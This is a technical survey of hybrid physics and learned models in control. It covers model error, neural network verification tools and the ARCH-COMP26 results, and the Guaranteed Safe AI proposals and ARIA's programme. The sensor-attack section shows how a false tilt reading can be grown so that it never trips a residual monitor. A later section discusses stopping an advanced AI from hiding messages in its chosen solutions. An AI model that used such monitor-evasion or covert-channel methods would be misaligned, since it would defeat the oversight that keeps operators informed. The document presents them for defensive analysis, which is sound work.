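The learned part can also help engineers find missing physics. *Latent State Space Extension for Interpretable Hybrid Mechanistic Models* (2023) lets the parameters of a bacterial growth model drift over time but penalises drift. To set the penalty, the engineer fits the hybrid model to noisy data simulated from the plain growth model, and strengthens the penalty until the drift disappears. Any drift on other data then suggests that the equations lack something. In simulations where the bacteria produced little acetate, which the growth model omits, the parameters stayed nearly constant. With more acetate, the parameters for glucose uptake and oxygen drifted. This drift pointed to the faulty part of the model but didn't reproduce the missing mechanism.

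### Optimisers find the errors

When a controller plans with a model, its search favours actions with good predicted outcomes, whether the actions are actually good or the model's errors make them look better than they are.

For instance, suppose a planner compares 100 plans that all end two units beyond a safety limit, using a model whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit. Each plan has only a 2.3% chance of looking safe, but there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 looks safe, and the planner will choose one that does. An average error measured on randomly chosen plans would not reveal this problem. A worst-case error bound would prevent it, because a planner that requires a predicted margin at least as large as the bound rejects all 100 plans. The tubes described earlier work this way.

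*V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal et al., 2025) gives some evidence of how much model errors matter for a learned safety filter. In its simulation, a car moves at constant speed, and a filter adjusts the steering to avoid a round obstacle. A network learns the filter's barrier function from recorded drives. The value of each state is the smaller of the car's distance from the obstacle and the best value the car can reach one step later.

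V-OCBF learns the barrier without a model because it takes the next state from the recordings. When the car is driving, it needs a model to predict how each steering action will change the barrier's value. A comparison method used the learned model at both stages. The table gives averages over 500 episodes.

| How the method learned the barrier | Model while driving | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
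| From recordings | Exact equations | 99.52% |
| From recordings | Learned | 98.28% |
| From recordings | Learned, half the training | 97.03% |
| From recordings | Learned, a quarter of the training | 96.32% |
| Through the learned model | Learned | 94.64% |

The first four rows use the same barrier and differ only in the model used while driving, so the differences in their results come from that model's errors. Unsafe episodes rose from about 5 per thousand with the exact equations to 17 with the learned model, and to 37 with the least accurate model.

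The last row, with 54 unsafe episodes per thousand, is harder to interpret. Searching for the best next state through an imperfect model would favour states that the model wrongly predicts to be safe, and the learning rule would carry those overestimates of safety back to earlier states. But the comparison method also trained its barrier differently, and such details can affect the results. V-OCBF itself fell to 96.53% when it was trained without extra weight on the best recorded outcomes. To isolate the effect of exploiting model errors, Tayal and colleagues would have needed to run the comparison method with the exact equations as well.

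They attribute the drop to steering actions missing from the data. This seems doubtful, because the recorded drives used random steering from the whole permitted range. The learned model also had no physical part, although the car's motion follows from a few lines of geometry. A hybrid might have done better, but we can't tell from this test by how much.

An optimiser can also exploit lucky outcomes in the data. When Tayal and colleagues gave even more weight to the best recorded outcomes for simulated walking robots with a speed limit, the robots broke the limit more often, probably because the barrier reflected a few lucky transitions. The usual precautions are to keep the search near recorded actions or subtract a penalty where the model is uncertain. Both leave fewer errors for the optimiser to exploit, but a proof requires an error bound that covers every plan the optimiser may consider.

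### The new controller changes the data

A model also becomes less reliable when the controller built on it takes the machine somewhere new. Even perfect data from the old controller may not be enough. Suppose the scooter has always run with u = −0.9x, there is no residual, and an engineer fits a model ax + bu to the records. Since the torque was always −0.9 times the tilt, every pair with

a − 0.9b = 0.3

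fits the records exactly. The true pair is a = 1.2 and b = 1, but a = 0.39 and b = 0.1 fits just as well. With these values, a controller that tries to remove the tilt in one step applies u = −3.9x. On the real scooter the result is x_next = 1.2x − 3.9x = −2.7x, so a tilt of 0.1 degrees passes the limit of 1 within three steps.

Physical knowledge can solve this problem completely. If the engineer knows from the motor's specifications that b is 1, the records determine a. Otherwise someone has to add deliberate variations to the torque.

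A network's error also grows in states the old controller never visited. Richter and Kilbertus trained hybrids on a simulated oscillator with two resting positions, using only motion around one of them. Around the other, the hybrid with the size penalty had about 14 times its usual error, with wide variation between runs. OrthoReg's error rose about ninefold. Its equations described the whole system, so they generalized better than the network. The Neural-ESO drone showed the same effect in fast flight with a network trained on landings.

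Retraining on data from the new controller often helps, but it produces another controller, which may visit different states again. An engineer can end this cycle with an invariant set, such as the scooter's range of tilts up to one degree. Any later network is acceptable if it meets the original error bound of 0.1 throughout that range and the controller uses it in the same way. The data must support the bound everywhere in the range, including at tilts the current controller never reaches.

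### Adding a learned correction to a proven controller

Instead of correcting the model, a network can correct the action. In a *residual policy*, the machine keeps its old controller and adds a learned term δ(x), usually trained by trial and error:

u = −0.9x + δ(x)

Adding a learned correction to an existing controller is attractive because training starts from a controller that already works. If the engineer sets the network's last layer to zero, the scooter initially behaves exactly as before. But this initialization guarantees nothing after the first update. A correction of 0.9x cancels the old controller and leaves x_next = 1.2x, so the scooter falls. An unrestricted correction can also destroy passivity, as an earlier section showed.

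The old proof survives if the software limits the correction's authority. With |δ| ≤ 0.2 and no other disturbance,

|x_next| ≤ 0.3|x| + 0.2

and the tilt ends within 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286 degrees, of zero. If the original residual of up to 0.1 is also present, the figure is 0.3/0.7, or 0.429. The old controller alone guaranteed 0.143, so adding the network makes the guarantee three times weaker. The network may still improve the actual ride. If it learned to output exactly −r(x), the tilt would shrink to zero. The proof can't count on this, because it has to allow for the worst correction within the limit.

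For a scooter that only has to stay within one degree, the limit could be as high as 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 1. A small fixed limit is therefore often stricter than safety requires. The limit has to be built into the software that sends commands to the motor, because a training penalty on large corrections makes them rarer but doesn't prevent them.

The limit can also depend on the tilt. With |δ| ≤ 0.4|x|, the worst case is 0.7|x| + 0.1, and the final tilt is at most 0.333 degrees. Without other disturbances, the scooter settles at zero. But the network then can't correct for a constant force, such as a heavy bag on one side, because its correction must be zero when the scooter is upright.

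Random noise is a poor test of how large a learned correction can safely be. Tayal and colleagues added noise to their car's steering and found that the largest amount, 20% of the range, lowered the share of safe episodes only from 98.28% to 97.94%. They took this as evidence that the filter tolerates inaccurate models. But independent random errors largely cancel, so over 100 steps they change the car's heading by about a tenth as much as a constant error of the same size would. A trained correction or a model error can push in the same direction at every step.

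### Attacks on sensors and training data

An attacker can choose the most damaging error. The known equations offer protection only if a false sensor reading contradicts them, which depends on the plant.

Let the attacker add a false amount b to the scooter's tilt reading, and let the software run the monitor from the previous section, with its tolerance of 0.1. A sudden change of 0.5 would trigger the alarm. But if there is no residual, the attacker can increase the false amount according to

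b_next = 1.2b + 0.1

and every reading will pass. The false amount grows just as a real tilt would, so the readings look like an ordinary scooter with a small disturbance.

Starting from an upright scooter, the reported tilt levels off at 0.143 degrees, within the proven range. But the real tilt reaches 0.09 degrees after two steps, 0.40 after four and 0.85 after six, and passes the 1-degree limit at the seventh step. The attacker needs to know the factor 1.2, which is in the equations that the defender relies on.

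If the plant were stable, with a factor of 0.5 instead of 1.2, the same strategy would give b_next = 0.5b + 0.1. The false amount could then never exceed 0.2, so the physical model would limit the damage. For an unstable machine, the engineer needs another measurement that the attacker can't alter, such as a separate tilt sensor.

Mass balances can provide a similar check in a bioreactor. With the pump off and the invented yield of 0.5 grams of cells per gram of sugar, S + X/Y must stay constant. To hide 10 grams of sugar per litre, an attacker would also have to report 5 extra grams of cells per litre. An attack on the sugar sensor alone is therefore detectable, provided the yield in the real tank hasn't drifted.

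An attacker who manipulates the training data can make the residual network wrong without touching any sensor during operation. If the scooter's software limits the network's output to between −0.1 and 0.1, subtracting the output leaves an error of at most 0.2, and the tilt stays within 0.286 degrees however badly the attacker corrupts the data. The controller with two models is even better protected, because its safety proof requires no assumption about the learned model.

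That protection ends if the engineer uses the same records to set the error bound. A single false measurement can make set-membership estimation give a wrong result, as the unexpected gust did earlier, and the safety check would then approve unsafe actions. The records used to set W therefore need stronger protection than those used to train the network.

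## Can software verify the whole control loop?

Software can prove that a small neural network controls a known model safely. The largest such proof in a 2026 competition for these tools covers a simulated drone with 12 state variables for five seconds. Testing can't replace a proof, because the claim concerns every state in a region. For the scooter, the first section put a trained network π(x) in place of the hand-written rule and required

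|1.2x + π(x)| ≤ 0.3|x| + 0.02

for every tilt x up to one degree. An engineer could test a million tilts and still miss a violation between two of them.

### Bounding a network over a whole range

Here is about the smallest network that satisfies the condition:

π(x) = −0.9 ReLU(x) + 0.9 ReLU(−x)

ReLU is a common activation function that returns positive inputs unchanged and returns zero for all others. The formula equals −0.9x, so the nominal model gives a next tilt of 0.3x, which lies between −0.3 and 0.3.

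The crudest way to check this is *interval arithmetic*, which gives each term a range and adds the ranges. For tilts between −1 and 1, the term 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2, and π(x) lies between −0.9 and 0.9, so the next tilt lies between −2.1 and 2.1. This bound is correct but useless, because it includes cases where both terms reach their maximum together, although they always have opposite signs.

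*Bound propagation* keeps x in the calculation. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most 0.5x + 0.5 and at least αx, for any α between 0 and 1. Substituting the lines gives

1.2x + π(x) ≤ (0.75 − 0.9α)x + 0.45

With α = 5/6 the slope is zero and the bound is 0.45, much closer to the true 0.3. *Branching* completes the proof by splitting the range at zero into two pieces. For positive tilts, ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so the next tilt is exactly 0.3x, which meets the condition. The same argument works for negative tilts.

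*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading tool verifies control loops with larger networks. The tool first searches for a counterexample by following gradients. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the region into smaller pieces and tries again, processing tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown". The tool accepts formulas that mix network layers with products, sines and divisions, so an engineer can enter the controller, the physical equations and the Lyapunov function as one expression.

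The older approach uses a *satisfiability solver*, which looks for a state that violates the condition. If no such state exists, the condition holds everywhere. The solver dReal cuts the region into boxes and applies interval arithmetic to each. When a box becomes narrower than a preset width and still hasn't passed, dReal returns it as a possible violation. Its proofs are therefore reliable, but the violations it reports may be false alarms. Li and colleagues say that solvers of this kind scale poorly, partly because they make little use of graphics processors.

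### Lyapunov functions, barriers and reachable sets

To prove stability, the software has to check that a Lyapunov function V falls. These tools search boxes, but the loop may leave a box even if V falls everywhere inside it. Li and colleagues therefore choose a level ρ and check that every state x in the box satisfies at least one of two conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(x_next) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and x_next is in the box

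Here κ is a fraction between 0 and 1. The states in the box with V below ρ then form an invariant set, and the loop settles from every state in the set. The loop's behavior in the corners of the box, where V is larger, doesn't affect this result.

A barrier function is enough if the only goal is to verify safety. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, trained a controller and a barrier network B together, then used a satisfiability solver to check three conditions. B must be at most zero at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and falling wherever it equals zero. (The signs are reversed from those of the earlier barrier function b.) If all three hold, the system can't get from a starting state to an unsafe one, however long it runs. In their main example, a car moving at constant speed has to stay within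 five units of a line. The controller had five hidden neurons and the barrier network had ten. They found that controllers trained this way usually stayed safe but could follow the line poorly, because the three conditions cover only safety.

*Reachability* tools need neither V nor B. They start from a box of initial states and compute, step by step, a set that contains every state the loop could be in. Any excess in one set carries over to the next. If a tool applied plain interval arithmetic to the scooter, the computed range would grow by a factor of 2.1 at every step. From initial tilts within 0.1 degrees, it would pass one degree at the fourth step, when the true tilt on the nominal model is below 0.001 degrees. Practical tools carry formulas along with the sets to slow this growth, but the proof still covers only the steps computed.

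### Adding a margin for model error

All of these checks concern a model. To carry a Lyapunov proof over to the plant, the engineer requires V to fall by more than the model error could raise it. Take the scooter with V = |x| and the controller −0.9x. On the nominal model, |x| changes by −0.7|x| in one step. If the residual is at most ε, a bound that has to come from the methods described earlier, then on the real scooter

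change in |x| ≤ −0.7|x| + ε

A decrease is certain only where |x| > ε/0.7, which for ε = 0.1 is the 0.143 degrees from the first section.

When the model gives rates of change instead of next states, V changes at the rate ∇V·f̂ on the model. If the gradient of V is never longer than M, the true rate differs from this by at most Mε. The software therefore checks that

∇V·f̂ < −Mε

This can't hold very close to the target, where the rate approaches zero, so every such proof leaves out a small region there.

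In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022) applied this margin to neural network models. They trained one network to model the dynamics, then trained a controller and a Lyapunov function with six hidden neurons, which dReal checked. They obtained ε from sampled errors and slope limits, as described earlier, and assumed that the slope limit for the true dynamics was known. They also assumed a known linear model near the target, which covered the region that dReal had to leave out.

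In their path-following example, the largest sampled error was 0.007, the slope limits were 45 and 108, and every point was supposed to be within 0.0001 of a sample. This gives

ε = 0.007 + (45 + 108) × 0.0001 = 0.0223

With M = 4.43, the margin has to be at least 0.099, and the paper uses 0.1. The arithmetic is right, but the sample spacing looks doubtful. With two states and one input, covering the whole region that finely would take nearly five trillion samples. Covering only the actions that the finished controller takes would still require at least 64 million. The paper reports using 9 million in another example.

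### One cycle of training and checking

The software that finds a violation can also help to remove it. Suppose the scooter's network was trained on tilts half a degree apart and outputs −0.3 at a tilt of 0.75. The next tilt would be 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which is above the limit of 0.245. The solver returns a narrow interval around 0.75, the engineer adds tilts from that interval to the training data, and training continues. The new network may violate the limit at another tilt, so the cycle repeats until the solver finds no violations. The cycle may never end, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail to find a valid Lyapunov function.

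Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, published a more elaborate version in August 2026. They assume that the plant has the form

dx/dt = A Z(x, u)

where Z is a known list of functions and A is an unknown matrix of coefficients. For a pendulum, the list contains the angle, its sine, the speed and the torque. In Ljung's terms this is an off-white model, and the neural networks are only in the controller and the Lyapunov function. If the measurements are exact and varied enough, they determine A exactly, so there is no residual to bound. The assumption that the list is complete takes its place. Extra terms do no harm, but if the real pendulum has a kind of friction that isn't in the list, the theorem doesn't apply to it.

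One of their examples is a simulated electromagnet that holds an iron ball 7 mm away. They computed the coefficients of six terms from 50 samples.

1. They built a controller and a Lyapunov function with 80 hidden neurons each. Subtracting each network's output at the target made both exactly zero there, and a final tanh kept the voltage within its limits. They first trained V to resemble a simple bowl.
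2. They trained both networks together. The training loss was positive wherever V was too small or didn't fall fast enough.
3. With the networks held fixed, two search methods looked for states that violated the conditions. Any they found went into the training data, and training resumed.
4. When the searches found nothing more, dReal checked every state in the box except a small ball around the target. A failure there would have supplied new training data and restarted the cycle.
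5. Inside the ball they used a separate argument based on the linearised loop.

The last step is necessary because V and its rate of change are both zero at the target. Interval arithmetic on any box that touches the target therefore gives a range containing zero, and dReal can't show that V falls. Near the target the loop is almost linear, and a simple quadratic function changes at a rate of at most

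−(λ − K|z|)|z|²

Here z is the state scaled so that the box runs from −1 to 1, λ measures how strongly the linear part pulls the state toward the target, and K measures the curvature of the dynamics. The function falls wherever |z| is below λ/K. After an allowance for the function's shape, the argument covered a ball of radius up to 0.0617, larger than the 0.04 radius of the ball that dReal had skipped.

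This step isn't fully rigorous, because Hu and colleagues estimated the maximum curvature from many sampled states, and the true maximum could be higher. In the magnet example, the proof would fail if the curvature were about 54% higher than the estimate. For the chaotic Lorenz system, the proof would still hold if the curvature were up to eight times higher. Interval arithmetic could provide a guaranteed bound instead.

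The method also handles noisy data. If the measured rates of change contain bounded errors, many matrices A fit the records, and V has to fall for all of them. The proof uses the inequality 2pq ≤ αp² + q²/α, which holds for any positive α, to separate the effect of the noise from the effect of the state. Training adjusts α along with the networks. The bound on the total noise grows with the number of samples, so more data made certification harder, though it still succeeded with 1,000 samples.

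The table lists the region that dReal searched in each example. The states from which the system provably settles form a smaller set inside that region, bounded by a level set of V.

| Work | System | States | Region searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Van der Pol oscillator, no controller | 2 | Within 1.2 of the target |
| Zhou and colleagues | Path following | 2 | Within 0.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Inverted pendulum | 2 | Within 4 |
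| Hu and colleagues | Lorenz system | 3 | Each state within 1 |
| Hu and colleagues | Magnetic levitation | 3 | Gap within 1.5 mm of its target, with similar limits on flux and momentum |
| Hu and colleagues | Inverted pendulum, noisy data | 2 | Any angle, speed within 2 radians per second |

Neither group reports run times, and both tested only simulated plants. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues expected dReal to handle a six-dimensional system and said their examples were low-dimensional mainly because the dynamics are hard to learn. Hu and colleagues assume the functions instead of learning them, but still stop at three states and leave higher dimensions to future work.

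### The 2026 competition

Reachability tools have handled larger plants. ARCH, a workshop on verifying physical systems under software control, runs a yearly friendly competition with a category for neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. Three of the tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, were run on most of them. The table shows how long each proof took on the harder benchmarks.

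| Plant and controller | States | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s | Not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Same robot, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

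The largest system that any tool verified is a quadrotor with 12 states. Its controller has three layers of 64 neurons and must bring the drone to a set height. The drone may start up to 0.4 units from zero in each position and velocity, but its angles and rotation rates must start at exactly zero. CROWN-Reach verified the quadrotor by dividing the starting states into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach succeeded only after the starting range of each position and velocity was shrunk a hundredfold. An aeroplane model also has 12 states, but the tools found a violation in that case.

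The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. The docking spacecraft has only four states and linear dynamics, but every tool tried on it has failed. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear safety requirement, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other craft. Simulated runs looked stable, while the set computed by CORA "explodes over time". The pole balanced on a cart was hard because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds has to analyze the network 500 times. CORA verified it only after the range of each starting variable was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

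Verification time depended heavily on how the controller was trained. In the benchmark, one network for the robot was trained on single states and another on whole sets of states, so that small changes in the input had less effect on the second network. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster than the first.

Timing assumptions can also change the verification result, so an engineer has to know which assumption matches the machine. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as acting continuously instead of at intervals. Under that assumption, a pendulum controller breaks its requirement, although the other three tools proved that the same network meets it when it acts every 0.05 seconds.

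The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, though JuliaReach has become faster. No controller in the competition has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

### Does a hybrid model make the check easier?

The competition doesn't test this directly, because all its plants are modeled by written equations with no learned part. But the calculations above show where known physics would help.

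Building known physics into the model reduces the margin needed to cover model error. The rate of change of a pendulum's angle is its speed, so Zhou and colleagues had to learn only the acceleration. An error in the acceleration can raise the Lyapunov function V only through V's slope with respect to speed. The slope limit of their learned acceleration was 634, against at most 33 for the true function, and the network's limit accounts for more than four fifths of their error bound of 0.038. If the network's limit had also been 33, the same data would have given a bound of about 0.008. A network that learns only the small residual left by a physical model can often have gentler slopes.

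But using physics for part of the model doesn't reduce the number of state variables. A Lyapunov check still has to cover the whole region, so the work grows exponentially with that number, as it does for a grid of measurements. Branching slows this growth by splitting the region only where the bounds are loose, but doesn't stop it. The quadrotor proof avoided much of the growth by starting half the state variables at zero and covering only five seconds, so it doesn't show that the drone is stable throughout a region.

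Physical equations can also make the bounds looser. For a product xy with both factors between −1 and 1, the best linear lower bounds give −1 at the centre, where the true value is 0. Halving both ranges reduces this gap to a quarter of its size, but the quadrotor's equations contain many products of velocities, sines and cosines. A plant model made only of ReLU layers is piecewise linear, so exact optimisation methods can handle it if it is small enough, while other methods work only with polynomials. A system that combines sines with a ReLU network suits neither kind of method, which leaves general tools such as bound propagation and dReal.

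Over many steps, the model error also accumulates, as in the tubes described earlier. If it adds 0.01 at every step and the computed set otherwise grows by 10% per step, the error bound reaches 11.6 after 50 steps, even if the real machine is stable. Lyapunov and barrier checks avoid this because they cover only one step, but someone first has to find a suitable function. If neither approach succeeds, the engineer can retrain the controller to make it easier to verify, or leave it unverified and put a safety filter around it.

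## What could replace physics in an open environment?

Every plant in the 2026 verification competition came with written equations. Nobody can write such equations for a delivery robot on a crowded pavement, or for an AI agent that answers a company's email. Researchers who want proofs about these systems usually propose a *world model* instead. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use this term for anything from dynamics models to video generators, and that a world model only has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose. For a safety proof, the model has to provide the information that physics provided for the scooter and the reactor.

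### Four things that physics supplied

Physics gave the earlier proofs a fixed list of state variables, laws that hold beyond the data, a limit on disturbances, and a definition of safety in measurable quantities. Some of these are available for a car driving among pedestrians, but almost none are available for a general agent.

| What the proof needs | Scooter | Car among pedestrians | General agent |
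|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | Tilt and its rate of change | Known for the car, but people come and go and some are out of sight | No list, since any web page or person's plans may matter |
| Laws beyond the data | Newton's laws | Newton's laws for the car, none for people's decisions | Exact rules only for parts of the environment, such as a programming language |
| Limited disturbances | Friction and wind have limits | People have a top speed | One sentence in an email can change everything the agent does next |
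| Measurable safety | Tilt within one degree | Distance to the nearest person | "Harm", which depends on facts that nobody measures |

A limit on disturbances doesn't help much if it is too loose. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 metres to the side of a car's path. The car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, starting 0.3 seconds after the pedestrian moves. If the pedestrian needs t seconds to reach the path, a car at speed v is safe if it can stop within the distance it would otherwise cover in that time:

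0.3v + v²/14 ≤ vt, and so v ≤ 14(t − 0.3)

The car then either stops before the pedestrian's position or gets past it first. A pedestrian who might run at 5 metres per second needs 0.4 seconds, which limits the car to 1.4 metres per second, a walking pace that is too slow to be useful. If pedestrians never step out faster than 1.5 metres per second, the car can travel at 14.5 metres per second, or 52 km/h, but that assumption is false for a child chasing a ball.

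Unlike yeast in a bioreactor, people can also learn to take advantage of a cautious controller. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) warns that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, so data from the first year may not describe the second. The paper also suggests that a car that drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once per million miles in the same conditions. This is weak evidence, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of passing that test.

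For a general agent, even defining safety is difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who follows it. Engineers could substitute something easier to measure, but a measure that tracks harm in ordinary situations may stop doing so once an AI optimises for that measure.

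### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose building the missing components explicitly. They define a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* provides a proof, or a bound on the probability, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

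The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, if possible by including more outcomes than can actually occur. This requirement is close to reachset conformance, the containment condition in the first section.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
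| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against known scientific models |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps drafted by AI, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of fundamental physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

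One system can have parts at different levels. In a hybrid model of a drone, Newton's law would rank at about level 4 and an unrestricted residual network at level 1. Specifications have a similar scale from 0 to 7, where level 7 is a complete account of everything humans might want in every context. Verifiers have a scale from 0 to 10, and Dalrymple and colleagues want at least level 8, where the verifier can report how much of the state space it has not yet covered.

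They doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and intelligibly. They would instead give each person a set of possible behaviours and require the proof to hold for all of them, as in the pedestrian calculation. For a self-driving car, they propose a detailed model for normal driving, a monitor that checks the model's assumptions, and a backup controller that relies on weaker assumptions and guarantees less. This closely resembles the run-time assurance used in aircraft.

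Their household robot example is much less convincing. The specification forbids harm to humans, but the world model they outline contains only home layouts, household tasks and constraints on the robot. A proof using that model couldn't show that a box left on the stairs is dangerous.

They also address errors in the world model. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the real system is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A robot that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps an hour, so to be 99% sure of a safe hour, ε must be below about three in ten million. This approach again depends on an error bound, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish one that small for human behaviour.

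### Can anyone write the model?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the initial conditions accurately enough. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, replied in the article's discussion that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience. He added that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable.

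Another participant objected that the approximations linking fundamental physics to everyday materials are local and rely on experiments. Someone who knew only quantum field theory couldn't predict how water freezes under pressure. For verification, this objection matters more than whether the fundamental laws are complete. Chemical engineers use hybrid models because they can't get a usable formula for how fast yeast grows from the laws of physics, whether or not those laws are complete.

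The argument about initial conditions is weaker. Nora Ammann, another co-author, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can bound a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value, and a proof can use that bound. Tubes in predictive control work the same way. Ammann also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its designers approximated the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs, and the robot beat some human players. As Ammann acknowledges, this approximation has no certified error bound, so the robot's success doesn't show that such a bound is feasible.

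A cautious model can still omit something important. Some advocates want DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make dangerous sequences. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biology this requires is perhaps a thousand years away. Ammann replies that the machine doesn't need a model of the whole body. To prove that a virus can't infect people, you only need to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, even if this test also rejects some useful gene therapies. That would greatly simplify the problem, but a virus that destroys crops could still pass, because the proof would cover only human infection. Omohundro prefers a list of approved sequences, which is easy to enforce but leaves the biological judgement to the people who write the list.

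Specifications can have similar gaps. A participant in the discussion of Dickson's article accepts that a programmer can prove software never runs two motors in opposite directions. But the programmer can't prove that the software will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet, since each request that triggers the bug may look harmless. That proof would need a model of every system the software might contact.

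Ammann replies that developers can specify which states are acceptable in a particular setting instead of defining harm in general. She concedes that this approach doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite such closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI to argue that it is important.

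Ammann does propose a way to contain an advanced AI. If the verifier accepts only a solution proven to be correct and unique, the AI can either provide that solution or decline, so it can't hide a message in its choice of solution. But practical problems such as scheduling deliveries often have many acceptable answers. For those, she suggests limiting how much information the choice can carry.

Two of the criticisms seem mistaken. Dickson says advocates promise a failure rate of zero, but Agustin Martinez Suñe points out that the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. Hatfield-Dodds argues that monitoring a system during operation would be pointless if it really had a guarantee, but every guarantee in this field depends on assumptions, and a monitor can detect when they fail.

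### Cheaper proofs

AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of hard theorems, so the objection that proof takes too much work is much weaker than it was in 2024. A small program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* shows that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. This result concerns the worst case, however. Verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet software routinely verifies small ones.

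Finding proofs more easily doesn't make their premises true. Given a bound of 0.1 on the scooter's residual, a proof checker will accept a proof that the tilt ends within 0.143 degrees of zero. If someone enters 0.01 instead, it will accept a proof of 0.0143 degrees. Only physics or measurement can show which bound is right. In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis from May 2026, Ammann likewise expects that as verification grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

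AI may also help with that part, for example by drafting models and looking for cases they get wrong. But engineers still have to compare a model of pedestrians with real ones, and if that takes a year of observation, a faster theorem prover won't shorten it.

Software is easier to model because engineers designed the rules it follows. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs about the software may have been correct, but they assumed that the hardware behaved as designed.

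### ARIA changes direction

The main public test of these ideas is a £59 million programme run by ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan had three parts. Theorists and programmers would create a common language and tools for world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use them. Other teams would apply the results to physical and operational problems. ARIA's archived *Safeguarded AI* calls mention energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

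ARIA dropped the second part in November 2025 and put the £18 million into better tools. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose AI had improved so quickly that these tools would be a wiser investment than specialised AI systems. ARIA later cancelled the planned second phase of physical applications and moved its main focus to cybersecurity, though the first-phase projects continue to their scheduled end.

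ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives a further reason. The agency had hoped that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but that hope proved false. Otherwise, people could normally have used such AI through a *gatekeeper*, software that releases an AI's output only after checking a proof. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

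ARIA's *Funded projects*, from September 2026, lists many theoretical projects, some already closed. A project at Birmingham develops *supermartingale certificates*, which resemble Lyapunov functions but only have to decrease on average, so they suit systems with random behaviour. The funding call still open then was for cybersecurity.

ARIA describes its work on pharmaceutical supply chains in more detail than any other physical application. The team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses, which it is now building and testing with industrial partners. ARIA doesn't report a supply chain running under a controller with a proved guarantee. It moved its funding before finding out whether the approach works for physical systems, so the change of direction is little evidence either way. Ammann still plans to return to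 physical systems as the tools mature, and is considering another call for applications in 2027.

### What a capable agent has to know

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict their effects, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove a version of this for simple environments in *General agents contain world models* (2025).

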